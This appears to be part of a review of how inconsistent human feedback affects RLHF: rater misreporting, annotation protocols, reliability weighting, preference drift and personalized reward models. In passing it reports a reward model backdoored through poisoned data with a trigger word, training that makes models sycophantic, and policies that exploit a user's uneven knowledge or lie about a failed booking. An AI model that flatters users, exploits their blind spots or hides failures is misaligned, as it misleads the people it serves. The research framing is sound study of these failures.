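A supervisor who compares answers can exaggerate her preference without ever choosing the kind of answer she likes less. If she slightly prefers one kind, honest choices under the Bradley-Terry model might favor it 60% of the time. Choosing it every time makes her preference look much stronger. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a supervisor always gains by exaggerating more. Exaggerating would also make her look unusually consistent, so a developer who kept only the most consistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did in their simulation, would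 tend to keep her.

Misreporting is easier to prevent when the question has a numerical answer. Suppose five physicians want the warning's prominence to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean is 5, and the physician who wants 8 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10. The median is also 5, but she can change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from 8. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on this idea by taking the median of estimates from different supervisors. Under extra assumptions, their method gives supervisors little reason to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of supervisors and comparisons grow.

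These theorems show what supervisors could gain from strategic labeling, but they don't show how often supervisors try it. Many paid raters have no stake in the outcome and don't know what rule the developer will use to combine their labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that raters become strategic once they understand the rule, and a company that trains on public feedback may attract people who already have a cause to promote.

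A hostile group could also plant a hidden flaw instead of shifting the model's general behavior. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested a reward model that other researchers had trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. Adding a trigger word to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the harmlessness preferences that the model got right without it.

### One consistent but fallible supervisor

Some of these harms would occur even if one person supplied every label and never contradicted herself. Suppose she slightly but consistently prefers answers that agree with her, and the reward model therefore scores them 0.4 points higher. If the reference model gave two equally good answers equally often, one agreeing with her and one disagreeing, the best policy under the usual RLHF objective with a penalty weight τ of 0.1 would give the agreeing answer about 55 times as often as the other.

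In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a general analysis of this process, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more agreeable if answers that endorse the user's belief score higher on average than answers that don't. Such gaps were common in their experiments and changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried. The bias can come from the supervisors themselves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that earlier research found people tend to prefer answers that match a user's views.

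The lie about the booking could also occur with a single, consistent supervisor if she couldn't see that the tool had failed. But her ratings would have no independent noise, because she would always give the same answer the same rating, though she might overrate some answers every time. She would also have no reason to misreport, because no other supervisor's labels would compete with hers.

A policy that targets particular users exploits differences between people, but a policy could exploit one person's uneven knowledge in much the same way. If she checks medical claims carefully but believes anything she reads about tax law, the policy could learn to be accurate about medicine and merely persuasive about tax law.

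## Protocols that reduce the damage

Before trying to make supervisors more consistent, a developer has to decide whether they should share a standard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written standard, so a disagreement means someone misapplied the standard or it has a gap. In descriptive annotation, people report their own opinions, and their disagreements are part of what the developer wants to learn.

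A company needs prescriptive annotation if it wants every answer about feverish babies to follow one medical guideline, and descriptive annotation if it wants to know how much detail its users like. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset creators choose neither. The resulting datasets contain too many private opinions to teach a model one rule, but not enough information about those opinions to represent them.

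### Clearer criteria

Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, gave each group different instructions, and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
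| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who received the short definition disagreed about as often as people who gave their personal feelings, and about much the same posts. A company that asks raters to pick the more "helpful" answer and defines that word in one sentence is probably collecting personal opinions too.

Dividing a question into smaller ones can also help annotators agree. In a pilot for *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020), one group applied a legal definition from the Maltese Criminal Code. The other answered a series of questions, such as whether a comment was negative and whether it targeted a minority, and the researchers derived the yes-or-no label from the answers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second.

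High agreement does not make the guidelines right. If they omit the rule about babies under three months, careful physicians will all omit it too. Röttger and colleagues also warn that guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if the people who hold them aren't involved in writing the guidelines. But outsiders can read a written standard and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated standards of anonymous raters.

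### Repeated and reworded questions

Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to build checks into their datasets. Repeating an item in a later session shows whether a person's answer is stable. Rewording the question shows whether the answer depends on the wording, and reordering the options shows whether it depends on their position. In a small survey, about 13% of participants scored equivalent content inconsistently when the wording changed slightly.

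These checks miss raters who consistently interpret the question in their own way. A physician who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeated question. To find these differences in interpretation, a developer has to interview raters about how they understood the criteria or compare the answer patterns of different groups.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat check in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, which made the test more reliable but easier, since it left out the closer comparisons.

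With only 75 repeats, the overall rate could be off by more than ten percentage points. A developer who buys 10,000 comparisons and uses 500 of them for repeats would know the rate to within about four points and lose only 5% of the new comparisons. Measuring inconsistency this way is much cheaper than repeating every item to remove it.

### More labels or more items

Suppose a developer can afford 9,000 labels from people who are right 70% of the time. If each of 9,000 items gets one label, 30% of the items will be labeled wrong. Collecting three labels per item and taking the majority vote reduces that to 22%, but the budget then covers only 3,000 items.

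Most of the evidence favors labeling more items over collecting more labels per item. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well a few people's labels predicted those of a whole panel in three collections of emotion labels. The second additional label on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

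Relabeling old examples becomes more valuable, compared with collecting new ones, as labels get noisier. *Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) showed this by adding controlled amounts of noise to a standard set of handwritten digits. The value of repeated labels also depends on their purpose. For tests of whether one AI model is better than another, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make the results more reproducible for the same budget.

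A reasonable plan for training a reward model is to collect one label on most comparisons, repeated labels on a small random sample, and several labels where a mistake would have serious consequences. The random sample shows whether the labels are noisy enough to justify more repeats.

### Order effects and ties

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), people favored the second of two answers by about five percentage points. They may have been more impressed by whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. If developers assign positions at random, they rule out the second explanation and keep the bias from favoring any particular model.

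The rest of the screen can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) collected labels for tweets using several screen designs and found that models performed differently depending on which design their training labels came from. The researchers suspected that button order and fatigue contributed, but had not yet tested either.

A developer also has to decide what people should do when they have no preference. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), instructions at the time typically did not allow ties. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers, so some forced choices must come from people with no opinion.

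*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forced choices distort how strong a preference looks, and supports this with simulations. An extension of the Bradley-Terry model shows the effect:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + ν e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Setting ν to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and larger values allow ties. At ν = 3, two equally good answers tie half the time. If answer A's true score is 2 points above answer B's, people prefer A 71% of the time, prefer B 4%, and have no preference 25%.

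| What happens to the ties | Recorded share for A | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| People have to choose, and toss a coin | 83% | 1.6 |
| The developer discards them | 94% | 2.8 |
| The developer keeps them and fits the extended model | 71%, with 25% ties | 2.0 |

Adding a "no preference" button and deleting those votes would therefore replace one distortion with another. The button also gives tired raters an easy way to avoid reading the answers, so developers should watch how often each person uses it, and they shouldn't infer indifference from equal scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score.

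### Training and discussion

Practice by itself may do little for consistency. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared annotators' labels for social influence techniques before and after they had worked on the task. The annotators became faster, but agreement between them barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and not at all among the other annotators. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442, although some of those changes may have been improvements.

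Having annotators discuss their work may help more. For *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), graduate students in political science divided citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. After a meeting partway through, a measure of their disagreement about where to divide the texts fell from 0.10 to 0.08. This is weak evidence, because the study had no comparison group without a meeting.

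Discussing disagreements can reveal problems that a third annotator's tie-breaking vote would leave hidden. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020), two attorneys labeled 447 paragraphs according to whether a legal privilege allowed the government to withhold them. They disagreed on 75, and 69 of those disagreements went in the same direction, so they were probably applying different rules and not just making slips. When they met, they found that many of the disputed paragraphs came from "talking points" for officials, a type of document whose legal status the courts had not settled. They then agreed on every paragraph.

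People can also reach a consensus because the more confident person wins. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) draws on earlier research to argue that how well deliberation works depends on the task, who is in the group, and whether they know how to argue constructively. Developers should therefore keep everyone's original vote as well as the final label.

### Weighting raters by reliability

After collecting the labels, a developer can give some people's votes more weight than others'. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and the raters' reliability together. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) gives a compact account of it. In a common version, the calculation goes as follows:

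1. Guess the true label of every item by majority vote.
2. For each rater, estimate how often they give each label when a particular label is true.
3. Recalculate the probability of each true label, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose a physician who is right 90% of the time marks an answer cautious enough, and two who are right 60% of the time mark it not cautious enough. If both labels were equally likely beforehand and the physicians err independently, each vote counts for its log-odds:

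log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, or 0.81 for two

The single physician wins by 2.20 to 0.81, with an 80% probability of being right. Outvoting her would take six of her less reliable colleagues. A vote from someone who is right half the time has no influence, and a vote from someone who is right 30% of the time counts as evidence for the opposite label.

How much Dawid-Skene improves on a majority vote depends on the raters. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, including two adversarial ones who were wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 94.4% of the true labels, and a majority vote recovered 87.3%. When the researchers replaced the two adversaries with mediocre raters, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. With those raters, a simpler rule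 that gave each rater one weight did no better than a majority vote.

Reliability estimates can also be wrong. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes a careful rater who shares items with only five others. If three of those five are careless, she will look careless too, because she often disagrees with them. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) suggests that when labels are scarce, badly estimated weights can make the result worse than an unweighted vote.

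A single reliability figure also can't describe a supervisor who checks medical claims carefully but accepts claims about tax law without checking them. Liu and colleagues review models that multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor β, which can vary with the rater and the topic. If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, a rater with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A developer could use estimates of β to decide which rater to ask about each topic. A workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, similarly adjusts the formula for how well a person can judge the answers. Its reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods.

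### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) built the Dawid-Skene idea into language model training with a two-stage method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO).

The first stage applies Dawid-Skene to comparisons, with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or they tie. It produces a reliability score for each rater and a most probable label for each pair. The developer then drops every pair whose most probable label is a tie.

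In the second stage, the remaining pairs get weights that depend on how strongly the raters agreed. If reliable raters split a pair so that a share p of the total reliability favors one answer, the agreement is

s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and the pair's weight in training is (tanh(s) + 1)/2. A unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3–2 vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) would weight both pairs equally. RGPO still gives the contested pair more than half the weight of the unanimous one, so most of the filtering happens in the first stage.

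Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They added it to DPO, identity preference optimization (IPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows the percentage of the time, corrected for length, that an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of a version of GPT-4, without and with RGPO.

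| Training method | Llama, MultiPref | Llama, HelpSteer2 | Qwen, MultiPref | Qwen, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 28.8 → 31.8 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 44.3 → 46.4 |
| SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 |
| IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 38.7 → 38.8 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 |

Every score rose, though several gains were small. On a second test with harder questions, ten of the twelve scores rose. SimPO gained the most on HelpSteer2, where without RGPO it had performed badly and left the Llama model slightly worse than before any preference training.

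The first stage produced most of the improvement. For the Llama model trained with DPO on MultiPref, reliability estimation alone raised the score from 35.6 to 37.5, while agreement weights alone raised it only to 35.8.

It is less clear that the method succeeded by identifying reliable raters. HelpSteer2 does not record who gave which label, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as a rater, even though the first "rater" could be many different people. RGPO also classified more pairs as ties than simple averaging did (29% instead of 12% in MultiPref, and 32% instead of 12% in HelpSteer2), and so removed many contested pairs. Removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about helped less, with a score of 36.1. But stated confidence isn't the same as agreement, and removing the most contested pairs might have worked better.

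In MultiPref, most of the people with the lowest reliability scores had labeled very few pairs. A developer should keep their weights near the average until there is more evidence about them.

### How weighting can silence a minority

Dawid-Skene assumes that each item has one true label. When people differ in their values, the method treats the minority's opinions as errors.

Suppose 70% of a large pool of physicians are lenient and 30% are strict. Each physician is perfectly consistent, but the two camps disagree on 40% of answers. Three randomly chosen physicians label each answer, and the majority decides. The strict camp wins about 22% of the disputed answers, because it sometimes has at least two of the three votes.

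A simple version of Dawid-Skene gives each physician one reliability figure. No physician in this example makes a mistake, but measured against the majority votes, the strict ones look 80% reliable and the lenient ones 96%. With those figures, one lenient physician can outvote two strict ones. After the labels change accordingly, the estimates move to about 64% and 100%, and the strict physicians win only when they have all three votes, which happens on about 3% of disputed answers.

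Filtering has the same weakness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for removing spammers (people who label without reading) from subjective datasets. Spammers were often less random than genuine raters, because some gave the same answer every time. Most methods removed people with minority opinions and became no better at catching spammers as they removed more people. Consistency filters can also change the majority's verdicts, as they did in the simulation by Ghafouri and colleagues.

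One remedy is to estimate reliability within groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model that allows each group to have its own true label. In simulations, the model recovered the labels of both a majority and a minority with a quarter as much data, and could distinguish systematic disagreement from spam. It was less accurate when disagreement was very rare or very common, and some items had too few minority raters for it to work. The developer also has to know which groups matter. If the dispute is between strict and lenient physicians, dividing them by age or sex may not help.

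### Discounting old labels

A rater whose standard changed last spring may look unreliable when her old labels are simply out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed non-stationary DPO for this case. It multiplies the training loss of a comparison from period t by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. At γ = 0.95, comparisons that are 20 periods older have a weight of 0.36, and those 60 periods older have a weight of 0.05. However long the record is, the weights add up to at most

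1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20

so the developer has about 20 periods' worth of data.

Son and colleagues divide the resulting error into learning error, which comes from having too few labels, and tracking error, which comes from labels that no longer apply. A lower γ reduces tracking error but increases learning error. For a simplified class of policies, they proved an upper bound on the lost reward that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for standard bounds that assume preferences never change.

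The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model by creating artificial drift. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 periods. One reward model labeled the comparisons up to a certain date, and another labeled the rest. The researchers then tested how well the trained model predicted the second reward model's choices.

Discounting older labels helps when preferences change late. If the second reward model takes over for the last 20 periods, it supplies only 20% of the labels, but at γ = 0.95 those labels have 65% of the total weight. When the two reward models disagree on most pairs, ordinary DPO learns the old preferences, while the discounted version learns the new ones. In the experiments with sudden changes, the accuracy gap between the two methods reached 20 percentage points.

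Discounting also helped when preferences changed gradually. When the researchers shifted opinions step by step from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods without discounting. Adding the date to the prompt made no meaningful difference. In a simpler simulation, keeping only recent labels worked about as well as discounting but took longer to train. When preferences did not change, the discounted version performed as well as ordinary DPO.

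A developer with real raters would have a harder job, because nobody announces when preferences change. In one set of experiments, the researchers knew the date of the change and used it to calculate γ. For a change 20 periods before the end, their formula gives a γ of about 0.77. At γ = 0.95, new preferences need about 14 periods to outweigh the old ones, so the model would still mostly follow the old preferences ten periods after a change. None of the tests involved people whose own standards drifted.

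Discounting older feedback can also make a change of staff look as if the raters had changed their minds. If strict and lenient groups of raters alternate every 20 periods, then at γ = 0.95 whichever group worked last has 74% of the weight. The model would oscillate with the work schedule, much like the learner with the alternating teacher.

A label's age is also a poor guide to whether it is still right. If raters last compared answers about newborns with fevers 60 periods ago, discounting by age leaves those comparisons with almost no influence, although babies under three months with a fever still need emergency care. On Chatbot Arena, people increasingly rejected both answers while their comparisons stayed stable, so discounting old comparisons would mostly have thrown away good data.

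Before discounting old labels, a developer can ask current raters to judge a random sample of the old pairs. If the original raters reverse their earlier choices more often than they do when a pair is repeated after a few days, their standards have probably changed. If only new raters disagree with the old labels, the pool of raters has changed. If neither happens, the old labels are worth keeping at full weight. Developers could also choose a different γ for each topic, so that labels about writing style lose weight faster than labels about medical rules.

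### Reward models for groups and individuals

When people's values differ permanently, a better or more recent estimate of the "true" label won't satisfy everyone. Liu and colleagues argue that developers first have to decide what to estimate, such as the average person's preference, a group's or an individual's.

The most direct approach is a separate reward model for each group, but small groups may supply too little data. Newer methods share most of what they learn between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses one called LoRe, which learns a few basic scoring functions V from everyone's comparisons and gives each person n a set of weights w:

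r_n(answer) = w_n1 V_1(answer) + … + w_nK V_K(answer)

The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. Suppose one scoring function measures clear warnings and another measures brevity. Answer A scores 3 for warnings and 0 for brevity, and answer B scores 0 and 2. A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would score A at 2.1 and B at 0.6. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would score them at 0.6 and 1.6, and would prefer B. The developer has to estimate only one number for each person, because the second weight is 1 minus the first.

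*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) explains that the PAL method also describes each person as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences. The paper's own method instead has a language model read a person's choices and write a description of that person.

These methods need to know which comparisons came from the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that nobody can recover individual preferences without that information. Suppose people split evenly between a long and a short answer, and also between a formal and a casual one. The totals are the same whether everyone who likes long answers also likes formal ones or the two tastes are unrelated. The paper therefore aims only for a set of reward models in which the share preferring each answer matches the share of people who preferred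 it.

Other methods get by with different information:

| Approach | What the developer needs to know about each person |
|---|---|
| Group reward models | Membership of a group, with enough comparisons from that group |
| LoRe and PAL | The person's own comparisons |
| A written persona | The person's own comparisons, for a language model to interpret |
| Ranking from a content profile | Past writing, such as reviews |
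| P3L | Nothing during training, but a new user has to answer some questions |
| Reward models matched to vote shares | Nothing, but the developer can't tell which model suits whom |

The content-profile method comes from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026). It did about as well as the best method that used people's comparisons, but the test measured how closely its text matched what each user had written, which may favor a method that learns from past writing. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) developed P3L, which uses anonymous comparisons to learn the main ways preferences vary and then places a new user among them. They tested it on simulated control tasks, not chatbots.

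Personalization helps less when people mostly want the same things. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models given no information about the user still picked the user's preferred answer 70% to 75% of the time, because individual preferences overlap with general ones, such as a preference for clear structure. Similarly, in PRISM, participants' own ratings added little to the pooled ratings of all participants.

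Measuring success is also difficult. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict how people would rate personalized answers, but the predictions correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. Trained raters agreed only moderately with one another. The paper suggests that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

### Personalizing to noise

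A personal reward model often has to learn from very few choices, so it can mistake the choices of someone with no stable view for a preference. Suppose a user compares ten pairs of long and short answers and chooses at random each time. There is a 34% chance that at least seven choices will favor the same length. If exactly seven favor long answers, the fitted score difference is 0.85. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1 and no other source of information, reinforcement learning would turn that difference into odds of nearly 5,000 to one in favor of long answers. The chatbot would then almost always give long answers to a user who has no preference about length.

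In a shared reward model, random answers from many people with no view would cancel out. A personalized model lacks this protection, so Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to check that a person's preferences are stable before fitting a model to them. Repeating the ten comparisons on another day would help, since a person with no view would reverse about half of their answers. Developers can also start everyone from the shared model and move away from it only as evidence of individual preferences accumulates.

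*T-POP* (2025) randomly reversed some of the feedback given to a method that learns a user's preferences during use. The method tolerated moderate noise, and its performance fell sharply only when more than half of the labels were reversed. Errors in the early and middle stages did the most harm, which could be a problem in practice because new users may still be working out what they want.

A reward model that accurately records what each person approves of creates a different danger. It would help a policy personalize its behavior, as the chatbot in effect did when it gave bad advice to the 2% of users who approved of it. Developers therefore need some rules that no personal score can override, such as the emergency warning for young babies.

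Personalization also isn't possible when the same decision applies to everyone. A developer then has to choose a rule for combining preferences, such as Nash learning.

### Choosing a protocol

Developers can combine these protocols, but the order matters. If they calculate reliability weights before checking for drift, they will penalize the people who changed their minds first. Personal models may also treat accidental answers as real preferences if developers fit them before checking whether each person answers the same question consistently. The table matches each kind of inconsistency with the sign that best distinguishes it.

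| Kind of inconsistency | Sign that reveals it | Suitable protocol | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Reversals in both directions on repeats, mostly on close calls | More labels, or reliability weighting | Errors that raters share remain |
| Self-contradiction | Answers change with wording, order or type of question | Clearer questions, random order and a "no preference" option | Filtering out inconsistent people changes the standard |
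| Disagreement from unclear criteria | Disputes end when people get more detail or compare their reasons | Detailed guidelines, training and discussion | One group's view becomes everyone's rule |
| Disagreement over values | People repeat their own answers and keep opposing one another's | Reward models for groups or individuals | The model fits noise or learns to exploit people |
| Drift | People reverse old judgments more often than recent ones, even if the learner is frozen | Relabeling a sample, then discounting old labels | The learner forgets what is still true |
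| Policy-dependent feedback | Judgments of the same action change with the version of the learner | Comparisons in the same situation, or a method such as COACH | Judgments may still depend on what people believe the learner can do |
| Incompatible demonstrations | Each person's demonstrations work alone but fail when mixed | Guiding people toward compatible demonstrations | One group's way of doing the task disappears |
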